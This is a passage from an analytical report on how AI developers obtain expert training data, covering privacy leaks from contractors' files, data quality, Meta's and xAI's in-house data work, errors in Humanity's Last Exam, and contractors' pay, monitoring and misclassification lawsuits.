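Automated scrubbing makes real data safer, but it can still leave identifying details behind. On its Privacy Filter page, OpenAI warns that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens, but even a low error rate matters when a file contains many identifying details. Suppose a tool catches 99% of them and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it catches all 40 in a file is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such files would still contain at least one identifying detail.

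Scrubbing is harder still for business secrets, because nothing about the figure 12% shows that it is the machinery company's surcharge. To identify it as confidential, a tool would need information about what the company's competitors already know. The contractor is more likely to know this, which is why OpenAI relied on contractors' judgement, but she also gets paid for submitting the file.

A vendor can limit the damage from any one mistake by giving each contractor access only to their own project. This would have prevented most of what happened at Scale and required little more than some administration. It helps less when someone steals an administrator's credentials, because an administrator can usually open everything. Mercor could better protect its customers by keeping each one's material on separate systems with separate credentials, but the public accounts of the breach don't establish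 how far it had already done so. Separate systems would not help if a vendor's new owner competes with its customers.

Deleting records early would protect contractors better. Once Mercor has checked a passport, it needs to keep the result but probably not the picture. It has more reason to keep interviews, since it reuses them to match people to other jobs, but it could store a score and delete the video after a few months. Some laws require companies to keep certain records, and Mercor might want proof if a customer later complained about an impostor. Still, none of this seems to require storing three terabytes.

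Audits can show whether contractors follow the rules, but only if the auditor recognises confidential material when she sees it. If 5% of uploaded files contain real client data, an auditor who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. She would probably notice the name of a real company. To recognise the bank's table of adjustments, she would need to have worked at the bank or ask it, and a developer is unlikely to send a bank its former employee's spreadsheet to ask whether it is confidential.

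A contractor might promise that she has the right to share a file and agree to indemnify the developer, which means covering its losses if a former employer sues. This may make her more careful, but she could seldom afford to pay. At $90 an hour, it would take about 290 hours to earn the $26,000 that the Ohio pension analyst had to pay, and a dispute over a widely used model could cost far more. An indemnity from a vendor worth $20 billion is more valuable. But payment can't make leaked information secret again, and the former employer or the person whose passport leaked usually isn't a party to the agreement.

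The easiest improvement for a developer is probably to stop asking experts for files from their past jobs, since they can supply the same kinds of task with invented figures. The table lists who each source of data exposes.

| Data source | Who is exposed | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of a developer's employees | Employees, people who write to them, and the developer | Private messages, performance reviews, code |
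| Tasks that experts invent | Experts' past employers | Methods and pricing rules |
| Files from experts' jobs | Past and current employers, and their clients | Accounts, strategy, personal details |
| A vendor's recruitment and project records | Contractors, and developers that use the vendor | Identity documents, interviews, training plans |
| Real users' conversations | Users, and people they write about | Health, relationships, material from work |

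## Whether contractors' data is as good as employees' data

The banker's task is a bad purchase if training on it doesn't make a model better at real valuations, even if the task reveals nothing confidential. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks a developer's own staff would write better tasks than contractors do. But employees' tasks may be better in some ways and worse in others.

### Five parts of quality

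The most obvious measure of data quality is correctness. To check it, a buyer can have other qualified people do the task without seeing the official answer. Eight chemists answered 600 questions this way for *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions. When two or three chemists got a question wrong, they picked different wrong answers in 77.5% of cases. If a second answer had been valid, most of them would have picked it. The published counts imply that GPT-5.4 missed 22% of the questions on which most chemists chose the official answer, and 42% of the other 36.

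Paying eight specialists per question is expensive. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used 21 models' answers to choose which of its 380 multiple-choice questions experts should re-examine. The experts reviewed 20 questions that every model had answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly. If nearly every model's answer differs from the official one, either the question is very hard or the official answer is wrong. This is a cheap way to find suspicious questions, but it can't give an error rate for the rest, and the reviewers came from the same consortium that wrote the questions.

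Agreement between experts is an imperfect measure of whether their data is correct. The professionals who graded GDPval agreed 71% of the time, and agreement that low can mean that the graders were careless or that good practitioners differ on the question. Experts can also agree and be wrong, since two bankers who retired in the same year may share the same outdated rule.

Realism is whether someone would get such a task at work. A buyer could mix invented tasks with real ones and see whether practitioners can tell them apart, which is a harder test than asking whether the tasks look plausible. Range is how much of a job the tasks cover. A buyer could measure it by adding more tasks from one source to a model's training data and tracking the model's score. When the score stops rising, more tasks from that source would probably add little new.

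Effort is the hardest factor to observe. Hours worked and the share of tasks that reviewers send back are only rough measures of it, and neither shows whether the expert did the work herself.

### Zuckerberg's argument

At a staff meeting on 30 April 2026, Zuckerberg said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", according to Common Dreams (2026), which quotes the leaked recording. He also claimed that Meta's employees are more intelligent than contractors. He therefore expected that having employees build tools and solve tasks would improve Meta's coding models faster than companies without thousands of strong engineers could improve theirs. He called this an "insight and hypothesis" (quoted in Blizine, 2026) and seems to have offered no measurements.

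The first step is true of imitation, since a more skilled person gives the model better work to copy. It is less clearly true of reinforcement learning, where the task writer has to find a problem of the right difficulty and grade it correctly. That requires knowing the field well, but not being the best at solving the problem.

The second step compares averages, but a developer doesn't have to hire average contractors. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and Meta's engineers average one standard deviation above a vendor's contractors. If the vendor could measure ability perfectly and chose only its top 2%, they would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the vendor's mean, well ahead of Meta's engineers. If it chose the top 2% using a test that correlates at 0.5 with ability, they would average 1.2 and still be slightly ahead. With a correlation of 0.3, they would average 0.7, and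 Zuckerberg would be right. So the claim depends on how well vendors select people, and no vendor seems to have published that. Meta can select too, but each excellent engineer it picks stops working on its products.

General ability is also a poor substitute for knowing the field. The best evidence is GPQA, where highly educated people from other fields answered only about half as many questions correctly as specialists did. Similarly, a Meta engineer may be smarter than the banker but not know how to value a packaging company.

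The argument for employees' data is most plausible in coding, because Meta's engineers have the relevant skill. But good training tasks also need tests that accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, repeats his 2022 description of the company's engineering culture, which mentions "shockingly little automated testing". Meta may have changed since then, and both its engineers and contractors can presumably learn to write such tests.

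Having many engineers has not been enough so far either. Microsoft's leaders see the code of their roughly 100,000 engineers as an advantage in training models, according to Holmes and Mann's *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*. But the article also says GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, may have lost much of its early lead to far smaller rivals such as Anthropic and Cursor. This is weak evidence that other things matter more than the number of engineers, since Microsoft may not have made much use of their code yet.

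### Meta's Applied AI unit

People who can write good tasks aren't always willing to, and Meta has tested this on a large scale. In March 2026 it created a unit called Applied AI Engineering under Maher Saba, a vice president. In April it began drafting top software engineers from across the company into the unit as part of a reorganisation ahead of layoffs, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). About 2,000 more people started in May. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta spared volunteers from that month's layoffs, which gave people a reason to volunteer even if they didn't want the work.

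By June the unit had about 6,500 people. *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI* (ddp261, 2026) estimates that 4,500 to 5,000 of them were software engineers, or one in every five or six of Meta's software engineers. ddp261, an outside forecaster, warns that these figures come mostly from anonymous employees and that Meta hasn't published any. The staff wrote coding problems and tests for them, and graded code written by AI. This was assigned data work, separate from the keystroke recording that Meta was running at the same time.

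Some of the Meta engineers had to finish two tasks a week. If an engineer did nothing else in a 40-hour week, each task took 20 hours and cost about $3,900 at Meta's median pay, more than two and a half times the earlier estimate for a contracted task. Complex coding tasks can be worth that much. Twenty hours per task also gives an engineer time to be careful if she wants to be.

Many employees in Meta's Applied AI unit evidently disliked the work. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff called the unit "the gulag", and that one of them took over a livestream open to thousands of colleagues to insult an executive. Even Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the reorganisation "atrocious". Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* takes its headline from an employee's words and reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged the distress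 in a memo. According to ddp261, he also used the memo to call the work transitional, promise new roles for people who were stuck, and rule out further company-wide layoffs in 2026.

One worker complained that the tasks were mechanical and wasted their skills. A contractor may find the same work just as dull, but she applied for it and can turn down the next project, whereas Meta's engineers had taken jobs building apps for billions of people.

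Some of the engineers whom Meta forced into its data teams left. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a senior engineer who accepted a lower-paying offer from Google. Meta also began offering large share grants to senior engineers who resigned, which it had not done before. If the people with the best outside offers leave first, forcing employees onto these teams gradually reduces the advantage in ability that was supposed to justify it.

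None of this shows that the tasks were bad, since people can do careful work they dislike. Nobody outside Meta has audited what the unit produced, and the little that is known about results comes from The Information. It reported that Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's coding agent, and encouraged them to correct its mistakes and submit the corrections. He said that their use and feedback had already improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, and that the corrections would help train the next one, known internally as Watermelon.

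Saba runs the unit, so he has an interest in saying this, and the published part of the report gives no figures. His claim is also about engineers who corrected an AI while doing their usual jobs. Their corrections are closer to labeled recordings of work than to the tasks his own unit was writing. Collecting corrections this way may be the better method, because engineers with a real problem to solve have a reason to care whether the fix works.

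Meta's models did improve during 2026. In *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, Siegler (2026) considers them back near the frontier by late August. But Meta also planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion that year, more than double the year before, as it invested heavily in AI, and it had hired many outside researchers, so the engineers' tasks may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Zuckerberg may have been disappointed. tbreak's *Zuckerberg reportedly admits Meta’s AI push is falling short* describes, second-hand, a later recording in which he allegedly says the company's AI work "hasn't really accelerated in the way we expected".

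### xAI's employed tutors

xAI tried something between contracting and conscription. It hired people as employees specifically to train Grok and called them AI tutors. In September 2025 it had about 1,500 of them on its data annotation team, the company's largest. One Friday night it dismissed at least 500, mostly generalists, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, which cites Business Insider.

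xAI said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including science, medicine and finance, according to Tech Times' *xAI Reportedly Lays Off 500 Data Annotation Employees* (2025). In early 2026 it was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that it had paused hiring specialists by June. The article contrasts xAI's approach with its rivals' heavy use of contractors from outside firms.

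xAI's turn to specialists counts against Zuckerberg's emphasis on general ability. xAI already had more than a thousand employees it could have assigned to tax questions, but it looked for accountants instead. The pause is harder to interpret, because xAI may have found the specialists' data disappointing, had enough specialists, or wanted to save money.

Employing tutors solves the problem of willingness, because an accountant who applies to teach a chatbot about tax knows what the job is. It also lets engineers work with the same people for months. But it limits the range of expertise available. A company that needs osteopathy tasks for only a few weeks can't keep an osteopath on staff full-time, while a vendor can find one and then send her to another customer.

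### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the expert-written material that has been most thoroughly checked for correctness. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 very hard questions from academics around the world, with a prize pool of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. Experts then reviewed the submitted questions, but they didn't have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

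FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The exam's makers replied with lower figures. In their audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across all subjects. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% when counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed. The makers also argued that a literature search can't confirm some answers because they draw on contributors' laboratory experience.

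An expert's answer to an individual question may be right even if it contradicts a textbook. A chemist may know that a textbook reaction fails in practice, and a good exam should have room for that knowledge. But nobody else can easily check her answer, so the buyer has to trust her. Even an 18% error rate is high for a test meant to separate the best models, whose scores may differ by only a few points.

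Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions for Alibaba. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions dealt only with formatting or the explanation accompanying an answer, so not all of the other three quarters were wrong. Their model tests give a better idea of how many were. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the remaining questions hardly changed, the faulty ones made up roughly a quarter of the total, close to FutureHouse's estimate. However, Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and check corrections, which may have favoured the answers models tend to give.

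The rule that models had to fail a question probably caused many of these errors. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached human review. If only 5% of the attempts had a wrong official answer, models would appear to fail nearly all of those, so about 3,500 faulty questions would reach the reviewers and make up 27% of what they saw. A five-minute check would then miss many of them, so the exam could contain this many errors even if its contributors were careful.

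Humanity's Last Exam is therefore better evidence about the effects of light reviewing than about the quality of outsiders' work. Its contributors competed for prizes and academic credit, which is not how vendors pay experts such as bankers. Employees who had to write questions that their company's best model couldn't answer would risk making the same errors. Meta could measure how often its own engineers make them by having outsiders solve a sample of their tasks, but no such audit is public.

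### Experts who hand in a chatbot's work

A contractor can also sell a chatbot's work as her own. The best-known measurement of this is a 2023 study of crowd workers, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. They paid a few dozen people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text.

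Those workers earned little for a task that ChatGPT does in seconds, so the figure is very weak evidence of what a lawyer paid $150 an hour would do. The lawyer has more to lose if the vendor catches her using ChatGPT, but she also writes better prompts, and today's models produce text that a reviewer is much less likely to question. The only evidence about professionals seems to be anecdotal, such as the complaint from one of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

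If an expert secretly uses a chatbot to write a rubric, the damage depends on what she submits. Model-written rubrics were far less useful than human ones in the RubricBench experiment, so an expert who has a chatbot write the whole rubric may be charging full price for a much worse one. If she has a model write a draft and then corrects it carefully, the result may be as good as her own work and cost less. But if she keeps the chatbot secret, the buyer can't tell which she did.

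Detection software can't reliably tell whether an expert wrote a task herself or had a model write it. If a fifth of all tasks are machine-written, and a tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, about 18% of the tasks it flags will be honest work. A vendor that dismisses everyone whose work is flagged will therefore lose good people. Asking the expert to explain her choices in a short call would probably work better, though it takes up a second expert's time.

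Employees can also have AI do the work for them. Orosz describes Meta pressing its engineers to use AI for everything, and a reluctant engineer with two tasks due by Friday has good reason to let a model write them. An employer can monitor its own laptops more closely than a vendor can monitor a contractor's, but a log of an engineer using AI isn't proof of wrongdoing when the company has told her to use it.

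### Whether models trained on expert data get better

A developer's goal is better performance on work the model hasn't seen. The clearest result is the improvement Gunjal and colleagues got from physicians' rubrics. The test questions were new to the model, but they came from the same benchmark as the training questions, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what those particular doctors like to see.

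Training on Wei and colleagues' simulated offices also improved a model's score on APEX-Agents, a harder test written by other experts. But models had produced most of the training data. This experiment therefore had the hardest test but the least expert work, while the one with the most expert work had the easiest test. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model trains only on contracted experts' tasks and then attempts real work from unrelated companies.

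Developers have surely run similar tests in private, and they can measure how each batch of data affects a model. Mercor's payments to its experts doubled between January and November 2026. Developers may be buying partly from fear of falling behind, but companies with their own test results would be unlikely to double their purchases of data that didn't improve their models. This is probably the best evidence that contractors' data is good enough, though it doesn't show that employees' data wouldn't have been better.

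### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment that compares contractors, assigned employees and work traces. Two older results address part of the question by comparing outsiders with employees.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI had contractors choose the better of two summaries, and their choices matched a researcher's as well as another researcher's did. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. However, OpenAI had trained these contractors closely, and judging a summary of a Reddit post takes no professional knowledge.

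The other result involves Databricks, a software company whose employees wrote about 15,000 requests and answers in 2023, with prizes for the most productive. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) trained copies of the same model on this collection and on several others, including one written by volunteers for a project called Open Assistant. The copies trained on the employees' and the volunteers' data did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but an AI judge much preferred the answers of the volunteer-trained copy. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, and the volunteers had written longer ones. The writers' instructions may have mattered more than whether they were employees.

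A proper comparison should start with software, because contractors, employees and traces of employees' work can all supply software tasks. Contractors and employees would write bug-fixing tasks from the same instructions, and the traces would be bugs that the company's engineers had already fixed, with the tests they wrote at the time. Reviewers would check all the tasks without knowing their source. At the costs estimated earlier, $1 million buys about 680 tasks from contractors or 480 from employees, so the developer should run the experiment once with equal budgets and once with equal numbers of tasks to tell whether a source did better because of quality or price.

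It would then train identical copies of one model, several per source to average out random variation between training runs, and test them on bugs from companies that had supplied none of the data. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from 55% takes about 1,600 test tasks if each model gets its own set, and fewer if all the models attempt the same tasks. Comparing tasks from employees who volunteered with tasks from employees whom managers picked would give some idea of how much willingness matters. A second round in accounting, using the developer's own finance staff, would show whether any advantage extends beyond code.

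If employees' data gave better results than contractors' for the same number of tasks but worse results for the same budget, Zuckerberg would be right about his engineers, but contractors would still be the better purchase. Meta could find out sooner than most companies because it has the engineers, years of their code, and a stake in Scale AI, which could supply the contractors.

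## Who carries the risk of flexible work

Developers use contractors partly because contractors can start and stop at short notice. If a developer wants its model to get better at reading chest scans, a vendor can find it a hundred radiologists to work 15 hours a week each for three weeks. Two full-time radiologists work almost as many hours in a year as the 4,500 this provides, but they couldn't finish in three weeks or offer a hundred people's experience. Allon mentions a Mercor project that took on 455 finance experts at $150 an hour.

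For the radiologist, flexibility means choosing her hours and turning down projects she doesn't want. Scale AI says its platforms are for "contributors who choose when and how much they work", in a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. But she can choose how much to work only while work is available, and either side can end the arrangement at any time. If it ends, the developer still has 99 other radiologists, while she loses all her income from the project. That loss hardly matters to a doctor with a hospital salary, but it can be serious for someone with no other job.

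### What happened to Katya and Chris

Katya, the former content marketer, found her first Mercor project interesting and well paid, although nobody told her which company it was for. Mercor cancelled it within days. She had been counting on the money to pay the two months' rent she needed to move into a new flat.

On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks on Slack half an hour ahead. Everyone raced to do as many as they could before the tasks ran out, and afterwards asked the supervisors for more, mentioning their rent or a child's birthday. Katya started leaving meals when she heard a notification. Her third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to write requests that a model would fail, in the same time and for $8 less an hour. According to 凤凰网, nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank.

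Software called Insightful timed Chris, the former television writer, to the second and prompted him to confirm he was still working if he didn't type for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that a task had run over were sometimes gone the next day. To look faster, he read instructions with the timer off, and when he exceeded a time limit, he finished the task unpaid.

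Unpaid work like this also makes a vendor's records less accurate. If a six-hour task appears to have taken four, a manager may set the next limit at four. One retail expert saw her limit fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the tracking software, and asked chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI, but tight limits can push people into using AI, which can reduce the quality of the data.

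### Monitored contractors leave work traces too

A contractor's ordinary job is writing and grading tasks, so software that records her doing it collects a work trace. Scale's platform Outlier records contractors this way on some projects. According to an August 2026 notice described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Outlier's tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale deletes most of them after seven days and video after 90. It can suspend an account or withhold pay because of what an automated check finds, in severe cases based on a single screenshot.

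In October the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alleges that Scale collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers through invasive biometric checks. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that it could turn the file of tracking data into a video of a whole work session.

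Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that monitoring prevents fraud and ensures correct payment. Contributors switch on the screen recorder themselves. No regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

Recordings like these could be useful for training. A replay of the banker building her invented valuation would show the false starts missing from her finished task. Scale says it doesn't use contributors' personal data to train customers' models. Mercor disputes the allegation that it shared monitoring data with clients. A vendor that wanted such recordings could ask for them openly and pay extra.

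### When the law would call a contractor an employee

Californian employers owe their employees a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* notes that independent contractors have none of these rights. Companies therefore save money by calling people contractors, which is misclassification if the law would count those people as employees.

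The traditional legal test for employee status is mainly about control. A court asks whether the company decides how the worker does the job or only what result it wants. It also considers who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts and whether the company can dismiss the worker at will. No single factor decides the case, so companies and workers can both find arguments in their favour.

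California usually applies a stricter test with three parts, known as the ABC test. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following, as set out in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*:

- A. The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- B. The work is outside the company's usual business.
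- C. The worker customarily runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

The banker can decline a typical Mercor project, and on a relaxed project she can work when she likes, which suggests independence. But Mercor sets her rate and time limit, tells her how to write a rubric, requires monitoring software and can remove her if she is slow. Part B, which requires her work to be outside the company's usual business, is probably the hardest for Mercor to meet because it sells experts' work. Mercor could argue that it only runs a marketplace, but it supervises its experts, and most marketplaces don't supervise their sellers.

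On part C, a banker who values companies for her own clients has a better claim to be independent than Katya, who had no business. But valuing companies isn't quite the same kind of work as writing tasks about valuation. A vendor has to prove all three parts, so it would probably lose most cases like these.

The traditional test is less predictable for experts. Reed Smith's *Worker misclassification in telehealth* discusses a similar suit against Mochi Health, an online medical provider. The law firm expects Mochi to argue that its clinicians set their own schedules, work autonomously and run their own practices. This description fits a surgeon who grades answers on Saturdays much better than it fits Chris. California also exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers and accountants, from the ABC test when they practise their profession. It is unclear whether a lawyer who writes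 tasks for a model is practising law.

Vendors could still hire experts for only three weeks if they made them employees. American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or $55 on the $720 of labour in the banker's task. After allowing for rejected tasks, this would raise the price the developer pays from $1,480 to about $1,550 if the vendor added no markup. Overtime and unemployment insurance would add more, and vendors would also have to pay for more of the training and waiting that contractors now do without pay.

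### The lawsuits

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in December 2024. He alleged that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour and flexible schedules, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice. Lou Pechman, a New York employment lawyer, said these facts "would establish an employee status under any standard", as quoted in *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*. Two more suits followed within weeks, including one in which workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

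Scale disputed McKinney's claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them, without admitting liability. A San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, a firm that represents workers, sees the payment as a sign that companies like Scale find the ABC test hard to meet. That is plausible, but the sum is only about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue, so it may not deter other vendors. The settlement also means the court won't decide whether the workers were employees.

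A worker represented by Clarkson, the law firm that brought the Scale suit, sued Surge AI in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the proposed class action alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. It is unclear how Surge has answered, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

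The case against Mercor involves more people. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that a plaintiff named White sued in a federal court in Texas on 8 May, alleging that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits. If all the $4 million a day Mercor pays contractors went to people in the United States, the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes would be about $110 million a year. The true figure is lower because many contractors live abroad.

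Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). No decision appears to be public. Few people would bring an individual claim over a few hundred dollars of unpaid time, so arbitration could spare Mercor most of the cost even if the claims are right.

Most known complaints about Handshake AI are about unpaid work. McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* summarises a Business Insider report in which contractors on OpenAI-related projects said that Handshake suspended them without warning in late December and January. Some said they were never paid for dozens of hours of work. Handshake replied that they had broken their contracts, for instance by exceeding its internal time limits or working from places the contract didn't allow. At least one contractor disputed this, and support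 staff told some that the decision was final. At least one contractor had previously sued Handshake over unpaid wages, and in another dispute the contractor reportedly got the money.

### What workers report

The most systematic studies cover low-paid annotators. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance. A union helped run the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so these problems may be less common among data workers in general.

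The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and scored 15 platforms on pay, working conditions, contracts, management and representation. None met basic standards of fair work, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Oxford report highlights poor conditions for AI gig workers*. The platforms included Amazon Mechanical Turk, where much of the work needs no professional knowledge.

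Neither study has much detail on bankers or doctors. At $90 an hour, 29 paid hours a week would bring in about $136,000 a year if the work lasted all year. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large sample of contracted experts, so the evidence is mostly interviews. In Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked for Mercor and Handshake, said the pay looked good at first but the hours grew, deadlines tightened and supervisors' feedback was demoralising. Her account resembles Katya's, but such interviews probably overrepresent people with complaints.

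Vendors that recruit experts also have many lower-paid workers. Allon reports that in late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people labelled data for $21 an hour, then offered them almost identical work at $16. Mercor said the new project was steadier and offered more hours, but workers would have needed 31% more hours to earn the same amount.

Developers can set minimum terms for their vendors. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reports that Anthropic says it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, and that OpenAI says it has rules on fair pay and workplace safety. These rules may help annotators, but a $16 minimum does not protect a banker earning $90 an hour from losing her project overnight.

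Some of the evidence is favourable. Katya said her first project felt like a proper job. Chris relied on Mercor for his whole income, and he knew award-winning producers and directors who quietly supported their families this way. Some contractors are retired or have a full-time job and want a few extra hours, and even the union study has a section on workers who value flexible and accessible work. Finding requests that a model can't handle can also be an interesting puzzle. People keep accepting projects, which shows that they prefer the work to their other options, but when those options are poor it doesn't show that the terms are fair.

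### Paid to automate one's own profession

An Emmy-winning documentary director wrote to Mimi, a screenwriter who trains AI for Mercor, comparing the work to digging your own grave with a shovel somebody has handed you. In the union survey, 52% of the annotators believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that after about a week the models no longer needed her corrections. She told an interviewer that her job was making AI "more of a monster", and she now works in sales.

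Part of the objection is that experts harm themselves, but they can weigh that harm against the pay. Harm to others is harder to justify. The banker earns $540 for six hours of writing, but if her tasks help automate valuations, thousands of bankers who never agreed to it could lose work or pay.

Her refusal would probably change little, as people often argue, because Mercor has five million people in its network and would soon find another banker. Refusals by people with rarer skills could matter more. Mercor has advertised for a physician with experience of primary care in Rwanda, and if the few suitable doctors all declined, the developer might have to do without one.

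Even bankers could have some influence if enough of them refused together, as in a strike, but their terms of work make this hard to organise, which is part of the reason each banker's refusal is ineffective. Confidentiality agreements forbid contractors to tell even colleagues who the client is, and American labour law protects employees who organise but not independent contractors.

Defenders of contracting can also point out that recorded employees help automate their jobs without extra pay. Being paid is clearly better for the banker, but it doesn't help her former colleagues, who are affected the same way whether the data comes from her or from a recording. The people who gain from automation may not be the ones who lose their jobs, even if Mercor is right that it will be "broadly positive" for society as a whole and create abundance. The threat to jobs is probably a weak reason for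 one banker to turn down the work, but a better reason for governments to help people whose jobs disappear.

### Consent, bargaining power and exit

Contractors usually know about monitoring before they accept a project, whereas Meta initially told its American staff that they couldn't opt out of it on their work laptops. The OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026) classifies Meta's recording of employees' work as an AI incident.

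A contractor's consent also has limits. Outlier's contributors can refuse screen monitoring and still work on other projects, but they can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale emphasised in its response to noyb that contributors agree to its practices. But in Europe, its monitoring notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis rather than on consent, and Scale must weigh those interests against workers' rights. European law requires consent to be freely given, and a regulator might well doubt that it is when refusing means losing paid work.

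| | Contracted expert | Employee assigned to data work | Recorded employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Applies for the work, often without knowing the client or purpose | Took a different job, and may have no real choice about the transfer | Took a job that didn't include making training data; at Meta, had no opt-out at first |
| Extra pay for the data | An hourly rate or a fee per task | Usually none beyond salary | None |
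| Bargaining power | High with a rare skill, otherwise low | A salary, colleagues and a legal right to organise | The same as for assigned employees |
| Exit | Can leave at once, but can also lose the work at once | Has to get a transfer or resign | Has to get an exemption or resign, unless the employer offers an opt-out |

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). Contractors can leave more easily, but employees tend to have more voice. Meta's staff organised a petition and handed out flyers, and Meta loosened the recording programme within weeks. Assigned employees also got concessions after complaints about morale in the Applied AI unit. Contractors who complain risk losing their next project, and most of those Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

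Being able to quit easily is most valuable to people who don't need the money. A surgeon with a hospital salary can leave a bad project, so contracting terms are probably acceptable for her. They are much harder to defend for someone in Katya's position, who carries nearly all the risk of cancellation and is least able to afford the lost income.

A vendor could take on some of that risk at modest cost. If experts work an average of 60 hours on a project and the vendor cancels one project in four, paying each expert on a cancelled project for ten extra hours would add about 4% to labour costs, or roughly $40 per usable task.
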